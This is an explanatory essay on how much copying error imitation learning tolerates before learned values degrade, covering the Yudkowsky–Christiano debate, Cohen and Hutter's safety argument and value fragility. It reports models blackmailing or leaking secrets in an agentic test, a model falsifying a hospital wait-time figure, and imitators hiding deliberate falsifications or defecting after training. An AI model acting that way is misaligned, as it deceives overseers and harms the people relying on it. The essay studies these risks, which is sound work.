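# How much copying error imitation can tolerate before learned values degrade

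## Imitation, copying error and what counts as a value

Imitation learning trains a system to act like a demonstrator, using records of the demonstrator's behaviour. The demonstrator can be one person, a crowd of people or another model. The copy is never exact, and any difference between its behaviour and the demonstrator's is copying error. Most current AI systems learn by imitation at some stage of training, so it matters how much copying error a system can tolerate before the values it learned from its demonstrator degrade.

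Suppose a developer trains a model on the records of a careful hospital administrator who has decided many thousands of cases, including which figures to report, which complaints to pass upward, and which patient to move up a list. On new cases, the model makes the same decision as the administrator 99.9% of the time. How the other 0.1% affects the model's values depends on which decisions differ. One copy might occasionally err on close calls, while another might lie whenever honesty would cost the hospital money. If such cases make up one in a thousand, the second copy also has a 99.9% match rate. At a thousand decisions a day, either copy departs from the administrator about once a day, and each departure can change the situations that follow. A 2018 exchange between researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) raised the question of how such errors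 affect a model's values in roughly this form.

### Policies, demonstrators and horizons

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes the standard formal setup. At each step, the system faces a situation x and takes an action a. A policy π gives the probability π(a | x) of each action in each situation, and the demonstrator's policy is written π*. The horizon H is the number of steps the copy takes before it stops or someone resets it. The training data are n recordings, each containing H situations and the demonstrator's action in each one. The data contain no score for how good any action was.

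Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to learn from such recordings. It treats each situation as a question and the recorded action as the answer, and fits a policy to predict the answers, as in ordinary supervised learning. The usual version picks the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable:

maximise Σ log π(a | x), summed over every recorded step.

Some treatments, including *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), assume that the demonstrator acts optimally. Foster and colleagues allow π* to be any policy and define success as doing about as well as π*. Their convention suits a question about values better, because even a careful person makes mistakes, and the concern here is how much the copy loses relative to that person.

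A 99.9% match needs interpreting, because a policy consists of probabilities and people do not match even their own answers that well. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people over three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated the same six comparisons in every session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison around 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when some considerations favored one patient and some the other. Suppose someone picks patient A nine times in ten. An exact copy, drawing its own answers with the same probabilities, would agree with that person on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of occasions. A copy that always picked A would agree 90% of the time, although its policy is further from the person's. A 99.9% match in answers therefore makes sense for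 decisions the administrator would hardly ever reverse. For other decisions, one has to compare probabilities, and the choice of distance measure matters a good deal.

Copies of real individuals are far less than 99.9% accurate, so the 99.9% copy is a thought experiment for now. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, surveyed them, and had a language model use both the interviews and the surveys to answer as each person would. On held-out questions about social attitudes, the simulations matched the person's answers 72.8% of the time. The same people matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time two weeks later, and guessing the most common answer in the sample was right 59.3% of the time. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found weaker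 agreement for similar simulations, whose answers had an average correlation of about 0.20 with the real person's. Both studies worked mainly from background material about each person rather than thousands of recorded decisions, so their task was harder than the administrator's case.

### Language models as imitators

Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, pointed out that imitation already dominated machine learning under other names. Object recognition systems copy the people who label images, and translation systems copy translators. Language models fit the description even more closely. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, treat the text so far as the situation, the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action, and the length of the text as the horizon. Pretraining, the first and largest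 stage of building a language model, raises the probability of whatever token the original writer put next, which is behaviour cloning with the same objective as above.

In pretraining, the demonstrator is everyone who wrote the training text, so "the demonstrator's values" is an awkward phrase. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a pretrained model can simulate many characters, real and fictional, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, a chatbot's values depend heavily on which character later training selects, and a small error in that selection could matter more than a small error in how the model portrays any one character.

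Supervised fine-tuning usually follows pretraining. Developers collect good responses to prompts, and the model learns to reproduce them. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this stage as closely related to behaviour cloning. The main difference from pretraining is that somebody has chosen the demonstrators.

Reinforcement learning departs from imitation. The model writes its own response y to a prompt x, a reward function R(x, y) scores it, and training raises the expected score. *Select and Improve* (2026) gives both objectives in one notation:

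- Supervised fine-tuning maximises the sum of log π(y | x) over recorded pairs of prompt and response.
- Reinforcement learning maximises the expected value of R(x, y) over responses drawn from π itself.

The second line has no demonstrator, so copying error in the strict sense does not arise there, and the concern is instead a bad reward function. In practice, the separation from imitation is only partial. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) describes a common setup in which training subtracts a penalty from the reward. The penalty is λ times a measure of how far the model has moved from the version that supervised fine-tuning produced. A large λ keeps the model close to that imitation-trained version, and λ = 0 removes the penalty.

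*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, says that imitation can teach a model what people can demonstrate but not what they can only judge, so the model copies the expert's path without learning why it was a good one. This slightly overstates the contrast, because demonstrators often write down their reasons, and a model can learn from those too. But the administrator's records would mostly show decisions, and many different sets of reasons fit the same decisions.

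### Where copying error comes from

Too little data is the most familiar source. Foster and colleagues analyse it under an assumption called realizability: the set of policies that training could produce, Π, contains the demonstrator's policy. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, the cloned policy's average rate of disagreement is then, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor, no more than

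log(|Π| / δ) / n,

where |Π| counts the policies in the set. Twice as many recordings halve the bound, and enough of them push it below any level one likes. The catch lies in the word "average", which runs over the situations the demonstrator met. A kind of case that turns up once in ten thousand decisions hardly moves it, and a copy can go on mishandling that case while its overall error looks tiny. Temptations to falsify a figure may well be cases of this kind.

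The second source of error, which theorists call misspecification, arises when no available policy matches the demonstrator, and extra data does not help. Rohatgi and colleagues give several examples. A model of limited size may be unable to represent all the variety of internet text. The same limitation affects distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate the outputs of a much stronger one. The demonstrator may also have used information that the copy never receives, as when the administrator hears hesitation in a doctor's voice but the records hold only the number the doctor gave. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, adds the averaging of distinct strategies. If half the demonstrators steer left round an obstacle and half steer right, a policy that can output only one compromise action drives straight into it.

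The third source is what happens to the model after the copying is done. Developers compress models by quantization, which stores their numbers at lower precision and slightly changes what they compute. They also train models further for new tasks. Users hold conversations far longer than most of the demonstrations, which doesn't change the model's numbers but puts it in situations its training barely covered. None of this has to look like an attack on the model's values. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which researchers trained a language model to write insecure code in simple programming tasks, and the model began to express a wish to harm people in contexts unrelated to programming.

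*Physical AI* also distinguishes the shift caused by a copy's own mistakes. For example, a robot that grips a cup slightly askew then faces a view that no demonstration contained. This shift is better seen as a way for error to grow than as another source of error, since a mistake of any origin can start it. The origin still matters for the remedy, because a proof that error shrinks as recordings accumulate doesn't apply to the effect of quantization on the finished model.

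### What studies measure when they measure values

Researchers have to measure a model's values indirectly, through behaviour that those values ought to produce. Four kinds of behaviour account for most of this research.

Refusal is the easiest behavior to count. Researchers send a model harmful requests and record the share it carries out, called the harmful-compliance rate. Answers to moral questions are nearly as easy to measure. Researchers describe a dilemma and ask the model which option is right, or give it a questionnaire written for people.

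Persona is the character a model presents, including its tone and its account of itself. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) complain in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* that AI research often confuses persona with personality. Their example of a persona is a middle-aged head of a grocery store who bowls and likes spaghetti. Personality traits are broader tendencies that shape how such a character comes across, and values are shared standards that guide conduct. A model could therefore lose a detail of its persona, such as the bowling hobby, without any change in its values.

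The goals that guide action over time come closest to what people ordinarily mean by values, and they are the hardest to test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment set in a fictional company, where models could read sensitive information and send emails on their own. When their goals conflicted with the company's situation, models from every developer in the test sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets to competitors. These models had done well on ordinary tests of safety and moral judgement.

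A smaller experiment shows the split between moral judgment and conduct within a single decision. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used scenarios written by the language models Claude and GPT. Each scenario had two versions, one asking the model under test which option somebody should choose and one casting it as that person. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office where the average emergency-room wait is thirty-eight minutes, but entering a figure below thirty would bring a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. When asked what Dana should do, the open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently picked the honest entry. When cast as Dana, it entered twenty-nine minutes in 20 of 32 runs. Across the scenarios that passed screening, about one time in five the model took the action it had judged wrong.

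The model could reason in writing before giving its judgement, but had to act by replying with a single letter. When Reblitz-Richardson let it think about the stakes before acting, its choices moved back towards its judgement. The lack of reasoning before acting therefore explains some of the gap, but not all of it, because the same single-letter format produced fewer violations once the pressure was removed from the scenario. Reblitz-Richardson also compared two versions of the same underlying Llama-3.1 model, one trained further by Meta and the other by the research institute Ai2, and detected the gap only in Meta's version. So training after the main imitation stage can determine whether a model acts on the moral judgements it gives.

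A model's refusals can also change without much change in its moral judgement. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that one model could stop refusing entirely while its moral judgement score barely changed (0.73 against 0.75).

People's choices also match their professed values only loosely. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared answers on a standard values questionnaire with choices in everyday dilemmas taken from Reddit. The two correlated at about 0.4 for people and 0.3 for ten language models. Each correlation rests on only ten values, so the difference between 0.4 and 0.3 deserves little weight. But both are low, which suggests that a model could copy a person's professed values accurately and still make different choices from that person, whose own choices might fit those values no better than the model's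 do.

### Comparing lost values with lost ability

A capability is something a system can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do. Values are propensities. The suspicion that imitation loses values sooner than abilities is therefore about two different kinds of quantity, and raw test scores will not settle it. Suppose compression lowers a model's mathematics score from 80% to 76% and raises its harmful-compliance rate from 2% to 6%. Both changed by four percentage points, but the mathematics score fell by a twentieth while the harmful-compliance rate tripled. Which one degraded more depends on how hard each test was and how much each score varies between runs.

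There is also a difference in shape. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from the standard model of test-taking, in which the chance of success on an item rises steadily with ability θ:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where b is the item's difficulty and a sets how sharply success depends on ability. More ability never hurts. A propensity can be too weak or too strong, so they give each item a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂:

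P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

with A scaling the peak to 1. One of their items offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15. A reckless chooser misses it by gambling and a timid one by taking the $10. Refusal works the same way, since a model that turns down harmless requests has also drifted from a sensible demonstrator. Copying error can thus damage a propensity in two directions, and a test that looks in only one of them will undercount it.

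As b₂ goes to infinity, the second formula becomes the first, so one model covers both capabilities and propensities. But the model doesn't provide a way to convert a difference on one scale into a difference on another. Romero and colleagues place 28 propensities on a scale from −3 to +3, but written descriptions define the levels separately for each one, and nothing guarantees that a step in risk aversion equals a step in benevolence, let alone a step in mathematics. The scale is also imprecise. When a language model re-rated the test items without seeing their intended limits, it recovered both limits exactly for 30.5% of items and came within one level on both for 83.2%.

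Park and colleagues' retest allows a more modest standard, which divides the copy's score by the score people get when their retest is compared with their first answers. On social attitudes, simulations built from demographic facts alone reached 76% of people's own score, and adding interviews and surveys raised this to 92%. In economic games with real money, the added material didn't help. The average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with everything, compared with 0.21 for people's own retest. Neither measure tests ability, but the same division would work for an ability test, provided somebody retests the demonstrator on both values and ability.

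## Arguments over whether an inexact copy of a good person stays good

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (March 2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to a plan by Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI. The plan starts with a model that imitates a trustworthy person. Many copies of the model work together on problems too hard for one of them, developers train a new model to imitate the whole group, and the cycle repeats. Much of Yudkowsky's critique concerns whether a group of good agents is itself good. But the plan also needs good copies, and Yudkowsky said it wasn't obvious to him how fast alignment degrades as imitation gets less exact. Christiano answered point by point. Both relied on reasoning and didn't measure anything.

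### Why exact imitation is attractive and out of reach

Yudkowsky liked exact imitation because it would avoid a problem he expected from reinforcement learning. If a developer rewards a system for writing programs that solve a Rubik's Cube, anyone can check that a program solves the cube, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else. In Yudkowsky's example, the solver also manipulates the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. He called this the X-and-only-X problem, since a developer can easily test for X but not for X without some hidden Y. An exact copy of a decent programmer would write solvers with no hidden transmitter, because the programmer would. The copy would also have all the programmer's other properties, including good character, without anyone having to define good character first.

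Copying someone exactly takes more ability than outdoing them. Building a Go program that beats Shusaku, a nineteenth-century master, is easier than building one whose games a scholar would mistake for his. A person is far smarter than a pocket calculator but can't pass for one without pencil and paper. By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky thought that a machine able to pass as human under any questioning would probably be smarter than any human. Developers would then have to trust a superhuman system before they had the trustworthy copy that was supposed to give them such a system.

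Christiano agreed that perfect imitation isn't plausible. In a separate essay, *Against mimicry*, he pointed out that when a system can't meet its objective exactly, the outcome depends on how it approximates that objective. The Go example suggests why this matters for values. A program could miss Shusaku's favourite openings and still play with his caution, or reproduce the openings and play recklessly.

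### Three inexact copies

Yudkowsky considered three ways in which a copy might be close to the original, and gave each a different verdict.

Suppose first that the copy's output is close to the person's in ordinary straight-line distance, with each output treated as a list of numbers. Yudkowsky expected this kind of closeness to lose the protection against hidden side effects very quickly, because changing a few characters can completely alter what a long program does. A random change of that size would usually just break the program, and somebody would notice. But a clever system could choose an equally small change that adds the phone signal and leaves the solver working.

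Yudkowsky thought a copy that behaves exactly like Paul Christiano, but with five fewer IQ points, would be fairly safe, provided the developers know for sure that this is the only difference. A slightly less intelligent Christiano would write slower solvers and miss some bugs, but losing five IQ points wouldn't make him want to plant a transmitter.

The last copy passes the Turing test, meaning that a human judge can't tell it from a human. Yudkowsky thought this standard gave no protection, though it sounds like the strictest of the three. The judge can reject a copy only for something he can notice, and the phone signal is dangerous because people don't notice it.

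These cases differ in what causes the errors. The duller Christiano makes mistakes because he is less able. Distance and the judge's opinion describe only the output, so they don't show whether a mistake was an accident or served some purpose. Yudkowsky stipulates that the duller Christiano kept the original's values, so the case shows that a harmless inexact copy is conceivable, but gives no reason to expect training to produce one.

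Small harmful errors are mostly a worry if something is choosing them. Yudkowsky suggested that the imitator itself might do so, since it would be a powerful system that might have its own aims. He also estimated how hard it would be to catch such a system by testing. Suppose the group it imitates exchanges a quadrillion messages. To get a chance to falsify a billion of them, the system has to move about a millionth of its probability away from the honest messages. Each comparison with a real person then raises the odds against it by only about one part in a million. After a million comparisons, each requiring a day of a person's thought, those odds have grown by a factor of about 2.7, and reaching a thousand to one takes seven million comparisons. Yudkowsky doubled this to fourteen million, because among a million candidate imitators a few would survive by luck.

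Christiano's best guess was that a cleverer test would need only a fixed number of comparisons for each bad imitator. But if Yudkowsky was even roughly right, a copy could match its demonstrator far more closely than the 99.9% copy of the hospital administrator does and still hide deliberate harm in the behavior that doesn't match.

### The conditions on D-imitations

Yudkowsky then listed what would have to be true for him to take the plan seriously. He wrote D for the degree of imperfection that the plan allows, and called a copy with that much imperfection a D-imitation. When a group of D-imitations works together and a new model imitates the group, again imperfectly, the result is a DD-imitation. His conditions were roughly these:

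- Developers can build AI capable of learning both kinds of copy before somebody else's unaligned AI ends the world.
- Both kinds robustly preserve the goodness of the people they imitate.
- A group of D-imitations is capable enough to perform a "pivotal act" (his term for a feat that would decisively improve humanity's position), the good character of the members governs what the group does, and both of these survive when a model copies the group imperfectly.
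- Developers can either trust one very powerful AI to do the copying faithfully, or safely combine many that they don't trust. The second option has to work with about 100 vetted people and a slowdown closer to twentyfold than a millionfold.

He added that if developers could trust one such AI to copy faithfully, they could presumably use the same method to align a powerful AI directly.

The second condition concerns tolerance, and Yudkowsky gave neither a value of D that would satisfy it nor a unit for D. His three cases suggest that no single number would do. The condition on DD-imitations is also harder to meet than the condition on D-imitations, even without counting the errors that build up when developers repeat the copying. People may have watched the administrator behave well for twenty years, but they have no such record for ten thousand copies, each working for one day on a fragment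 of a problem that none of them sees whole. Yudkowsky wanted copies that would remain good people under that kind of strain.

### Christiano's replies

Christiano agreed that nobody can rely on perfect imitation to solve the X-and-only-X problem, and said his plan had never depended on it. He proposed two safeguards rather than defending a value of D.

In informed oversight, a smarter system examines a weaker one's action and tries to tell whether the weaker system optimised it for some bad consequence. The overseer needs to see how the weaker system chose the action, which it might do by sharing some of the same internal numbers. Training for the worst case means finding the situations in which the system is especially likely to do harm, proving that it won't, or understanding its internals well enough to see why it won't. Christiano called both hard problems, and said that if either turned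 out to be impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

With those safeguards in place, he expected to train imperfect copies that would "mess up all over the place" without pursuing bad ends. The group would still have to make up for their incompetence, but he wanted a setup in which "being a lot dumber doesn't break alignment". In effect, he was trying to make every copy, however inexact, resemble the duller Christiano.

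This argument stems from a disagreement about where misalignment comes from. Christiano thought that it results from specific optimisation pressures and doesn't arise merely because a system departs from human behaviour. On that view, a copy could behave very differently from its demonstrator and still be harmless. One commenter objected that such pressures exist even among ordinary people, as when an employee's interests differ from the employer's. Christiano answered that he had stated a goal and hadn't claimed to have reached it. He listed some pressures that still worried him, including selection among ideas as they spread through the group and harmful goal-directed behaviour that the human policy might produce in some situations.

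Another commenter suggested that Christiano's plan could tolerate more error, because an assistant that accepts correction and avoids catastrophes doesn't need a complete copy of anyone's values, and people could repair its remaining faults. The commenter thought this depended on whether a slightly uncorrectable assistant tends to become more or less correctable as training continues. The logic seems right to me, but nobody in the exchange had evidence for either outcome.

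### The case that imitators are safe

Yudkowsky's worry depends on the imitator having its own aims. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that training aimed purely at imitation is unlikely to produce such an imitator. Their claim about extinction is that an advanced system that learns to imitate humans would very likely not gain total control over humanity and then cause or allow everyone to die.

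The core argument is that advanced imitators will probably not gain total control over humanity and accept human extinction, because they will probably imitate humans well. No human has ever gained such control, and very few who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one.

Cohen and Hutter think this puts the burden of proof on the other side. A reinforcement learner might understand what people want and still do something else, because it picks actions for their reward. An imitator that understands what a person would do has no such reason to deviate, because it is trained only to predict accurately. Cohen and Hutter therefore expect greater ability to make the imitation more accurate, whereas Yudkowsky expects it to make the imitator better at hiding harmful errors.

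They then rebut six arguments for the opposite conclusion. Two of these bear most directly on inexact copies, because each describes a way a small error could become dangerous.

### Krueger's objection: optimal behaviour may be simpler

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that imitating people could be dangerous because people plan. A flexible model that favours simple explanations should learn something like a human planning process when it learns to imitate human decisions, but it probably won't learn exactly the right one. It might therefore plan towards goals that its demonstrator doesn't share, and such planning tends to involve dangerous intermediate goals.

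Krueger's example is a person who plans only a certain distance ahead, or who limits how much any outcome is worth. A copy might learn the planning but miss the limit. Leaving out the limit is a small error in a description of the person, and even makes the description shorter. The resulting copy would pursue its aims more thoroughly than the original and without the original's restraint, which is roughly the reverse of the duller Christiano.

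He was quite uncertain about this. He noted that mistakes in imitation might be relatively harmless. He also noted that a person may base decisions on context the copy lacks, which could make the learned solution look very different, and that developers might restrict the model so that it can't learn to plan.

Cohen and Hutter restate the objection in four steps:

1. "Accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would".
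2. For some of the recorded human actions, the simplest description will be that they accomplish X optimally.
3. In similar situations, the imitator will therefore pursue X optimally.
4. The optimal way to pursue X usually involves taking control of humanity, so as to direct all resources towards X.

They reject the second and third steps. Against the third, they point out that a predictor has to account for all its data. A model that behaves like a human in most situations and like a perfect optimiser in a few special ones is more complicated than a model that always behaves like a human. Developers also couldn't easily remove the ordinary human behaviour from the data, because people can't recognise which actions are optimal.

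Against the second step, they say that no human has ever acted optimally in the sense the fourth step requires. Somebody who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is trying very hard, but isn't taking over the world to make sure the paper is good. They think the objection is appealing because it mixes up these two ideas of competence. The fact that the two descriptions differ by only a small edit doesn't help the objection, because an advanced learning algorithm will probably make that edit if it gives a better account of the data.

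This argument works well against the extreme version of Krueger's worry, because a planner with no limits would behave strangely even in ordinary situations, and its behavior wouldn't match the records. A milder error is harder to dismiss. Suppose the administrator cares about the hospital's finances but would never gain leverage over the board to protect them. The records show that restraint only if the administrator once had the chance to gain such leverage and didn't take it. A copy with slightly weaker restraint could agree with nearly every recorded decision, so correcting it would barely improve the fit. A half-trained model is also a difficult case, because it might learn planning in general before it learns the human limits on planning, and Cohen and Hutter's argument is about advanced imitators that already imitate well.

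### Goal-directed parts inside an imitator

The other objection comes from a 2023 remark by Yudkowsky. If a system can simulate a human who reasons from ends to means, then some part of the system can reason that way. As Cohen and Hutter reconstruct the argument, that part will probably discover that the best way to achieve its ends is to gain control over humans, and will do so.

Some argue that reasoning about means and ends can refer to two different things. One is the way humans do it, which is a bit lazy but often works quite well. An imitator needs this kind of reasoning to predict humans. It has no evident use for the other kind, which would lead a system to seize every available resource.

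Their more basic reply is that computing a plan and carrying it out are separate operations. A planning routine takes a goal, a set of available actions, and a description of what those actions would do, and it returns a plan. Suppose the goal is to manufacture computers, and the actions are keystrokes that send emails and access a bank account. The routine can work out the right keystrokes, but no computers get made unless something sends the emails and uses the account.

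The one exception would be if the available actions were "write these values into this computer's memory", because returning the routine's plan would also carry it out. But an imitator contains the routine because it has to predict people, and people don't plan by writing values into the imitator's memory. So imitation gives no reason to expect the routine to receive such actions as inputs.

I find this

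 convincing as an answer to the fear that a part of the system will seize control for its own ends. It doesn't help with a miscopied goal. If the imitator predicts what the administrator would do, and gets the administrator's priorities slightly wrong, the resulting plan is the imitator's ordinary output. Wherever developers have connected that output to an email account, the plan takes effect, and no part of the system has to hijack anything.

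A related argument comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019), which is mainly about reinforcement learning. Applied to imitation, the argument is that a model could contain a goal-directed part that imitates humans faithfully during training, so that training leaves it unchanged, and then pursues its own goal after release. This would be the worst kind of copying error, because no comparison made during training would reveal it.

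Cohen and Hutter give two replies. First, a goal-directed part would need to believe that it lives in a lasting world where its outputs during training affect its future. Predicting humans doesn't require that belief, because everything that matters to the prediction happens before the computation ends. Second, the part's only useful job during training would be to approve the output of whatever other part computes human behaviour, which they say takes no intelligence. Training should therefore replace the goal-directed part with a constant "yes", or wear it down and use its capacity for something else. They admit that this second reply depends on the network's design and gets more complicated where the two parts share the same internal numbers.

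### Whether a catastrophic act would be an obvious failure of imitation

Grilo (2024) shared a preprint of Cohen and Hutter's paper on an online forum, where Matthew Barnett accepted the conclusion but not the reasoning. Barnett wrote that no human has ever controlled all of humanity because none has been able to, which doesn't show that none would choose to. There is no data on what people do with that much power, so a faithful copy that acquired it might well use it. Grilo replied that most people have little wish to take large risks for ever more wealth, and that people usually gain power gradually. Barnett thought many people would take ten trillion dollars without broad consent if they could, and said he would be surprised if the share were below 10%.

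Barnett thought imitators were safe because they wouldn't be powerful enough to take over. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives reasons to doubt this. An imitator learns from almost everyone who has written anything, so its knowledge can exceed any one person's. It can also use search programs and other tools faster than people can, and run as many copies. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* likewise warns that human-like drives could be dangerous in a system with superhuman capabilities. If imitators become that powerful, they will have to act in situations that no demonstrator faced, where they will be guessing what a human would do.

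Training may not enforce the right behavior even when it is clear what that behavior is. Anyone who saw a copy of the administrator seize control of a country would know that something had gone wrong. But training compares the copy with the administrator only in recorded situations, and the rare ones barely affect the average error. Cohen and Hutter must therefore also assume that a model which imitates well on its data will imitate well elsewhere. This is plausible for blatant acts, because the simplest explanation of the data is that humans produced it.

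In the discussion of Krueger's post, one commenter imagined a discriminator, a second model that tries to tell the copy from the person. The commenter thought it could easily learn that the person wouldn't take over a laboratory with weapons, but might need to see the imitator's internal workings to catch a subtle route to control. Krueger answered that he didn't expect anyone to have such an ideal discriminator in time to help with practical systems.

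Harm can also come from acts that each look entirely human. Real administrators sometimes make a waiting-time figure look better than it is. If the original would do so once in ten years and the copy does so once a month, no single false figure reveals the difference. Somebody would have to compare long histories and know which figures were false.

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed an imitator with a firmer guarantee. It deliberately underestimates the probability of every action and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator what to do. They proved that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, its probability with the imitator in charge has an upper limit. The imitator asks fewer questions over time.

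Today's language models don't work like this, and nobody yet knows a practical way to approximate the method, as Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They also examine the penalty that keeps a model close to its imitation-trained version during reinforcement learning, and find that it no longer reliably controls an advanced agent if that version is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy. The theory concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of reasoning that no real system carries out, so the result suggests a risk for neural networks but doesn't prove it. It still means the safety argument for pure imitators doesn't automatically apply to chatbots that have gone through reinforcement learning.

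### Whether avoiding extinction means keeping values

Suppose Cohen and Hutter are right about extinction. Their second premise, that very few humans would accept it, applies to swindlers and corrupt officials as well as to careful administrators. A copy of a careful administrator could end up acting like a swindler and still be a good imitation of *a* human. Nearly every kind of person is unwilling to wipe out humanity, so a copy can probably contain a lot of error before it loses that unwillingness. Far fewer kinds of people stay honest when it costs the hospital money, so a smaller error could be enough to make a copy dishonest in that situation.

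The two sides can both be partly right because they address different claims. Yudkowsky asked for copies that robustly preserve a particular person's goodness, even inside a huge organisation that none of them understands. Cohen and Hutter argue only that the copies won't kill everyone, not that a copy of a good person stays good.

Geoffrey Miller also objected in the forum discussion that some people do want mass death, and that an imitator might copy them. Grilo replied that such groups won't train the most powerful models. Miller's objection has no bearing on copying error when the demonstrator is a single good person, but it matters more for language models, where selecting the wrong character could replace a good demonstrator with a bad one.

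The more common danger is probably a copy with roughly the right character but somewhat wrong priorities. The harm it would do depends partly on its power and partly on whether strong optimisation for slightly different values leads to outcomes that are poor by the original values (value fragility).

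## Arguments over whether slightly wrong values lead to bad outcomes

A copy with slightly wrong priorities may do little damage while it decides which patient moves up a list, but value fragility becomes a concern once the copy has great power. Yudkowsky made the original case in *Value is Fragile* (2009), nine years before his exchange with Christiano. He wrote that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit, in detail, both human morals and the standards people use to revise them.

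His examples are minds that have almost all of human value and lack one part. A mind without boredom finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky wasn't sure that this last mind is possible.)

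In response to the objection that a superintelligence would notice how pointless its goal was, Yudkowsky argued that boredom is a particular mechanism that evolution happened to give humans. He argued that most minds that maximise something would explore only as much as efficiency required, then repeat the best thing they had found, and that without boredom they would have no reason to object to the repetition.

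Yudkowsky's claim is narrower than people sometimes remember. He wrote that human value has more than one component whose loss alone would destroy all value, but he explicitly denied that every loss would. He also left most of the argument to his earlier writing. Each of his examples removes a whole component of human value, whereas a copy of the hospital administrator would more likely have all of the administrator's concerns but weight some of them slightly wrong.

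### Extreme optimisation, reflection and mild optimisation

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument that slightly wrong values lead to bad outcomes. It builds on Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that tracks something well tends to stop tracking it once people optimise for the measure. The true values and the slightly wrong ones rank familiar options in mostly the same way. A very powerful optimiser searches a far larger set of options, and over most of that set the two rankings may differ. If they are completely unrelated there, an option's top score on the wrong values is no evidence about its true value. The expected result is then no better than an option picked at random from the whole set, which would be a random arrangement of matter and worth nothing to most people.

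Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the agreement breaks down. The conclusion also doesn't hold for some pairs of values. A person who wants at least one paperclip to exist will be content in a universe full of them. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering can accept a universe of paperclips or bare rock, since neither suffers. And an agent whose wants take few resources to satisfy might need only a little concern for other people's values to leave them a good future.

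Yudkowsky now puts less weight on the missing-component version. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), quotes him explaining why he and Nate Soares don't press the 2009 thesis very hard in their recent book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky thinks current methods are too crude to produce an AI that cares about love and happiness and leaves out only music and freedom. He expects training to get some parts of human values roughly right in the situations it covers, but he expects the outcome that maximises those parts to lie far outside those situations and look nothing like what the developers wanted.

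Whether values diverge on reflection is a separate question from whether value is fragile under extreme optimisation. Two people with slightly different moral views might agree after thinking everything through, or they might end up further apart. Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the writer Scott Alexander, who likens moral theories to train lines that share a track through the familiar stations and then run to opposite ends of the map. Nearly every theory condemns stealing from the poor, but the theories would recommend very different things if their followers were to rearrange the universe.

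This is a problem for the fragility argument, because the argument puts no lower limit on how small a difference in values could ruin the future. Carlsmith has friends who would happily accept endless bliss without contact with reality, which is one of Yudkowsky's examples of a worthless future. In the extreme case, the argument implies that a person who reads a book and changes slightly becomes a threat to everything they used to value. One could accept this, or hope that people's values converge on reflection, but Carlsmith points out that nobody has shown they do.

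The same point gives a rough standard for copies. The administrator's values will probably shift over the next ten years even without copying. If the copy's values are closer to the administrator's present values than the administrator's will be in ten years, fragility alone is a poor reason to trust the older administrator with a job and refuse it to the copy. There may be other reasons to refuse the copy, such as its power or how hard it is to correct.

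Most of these examples involve extreme optimisation. It's less clear what happens when a system pursues slightly wrong values mildly. Even mild pursuit of paperclips produces little that people want, but paperclips are a long way from human values. Carlsmith suggests imagining an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly wrong concepts of all three. Its concept of honesty might permit a misleading chart as long as every number on it is correct. On ordinary requests, this AI would behave almost exactly like a properly honest one. Carlsmith thinks it's an open question how much optimisation, and in what settings, would make the two behave radically differently.

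### The kind of error and what follows it

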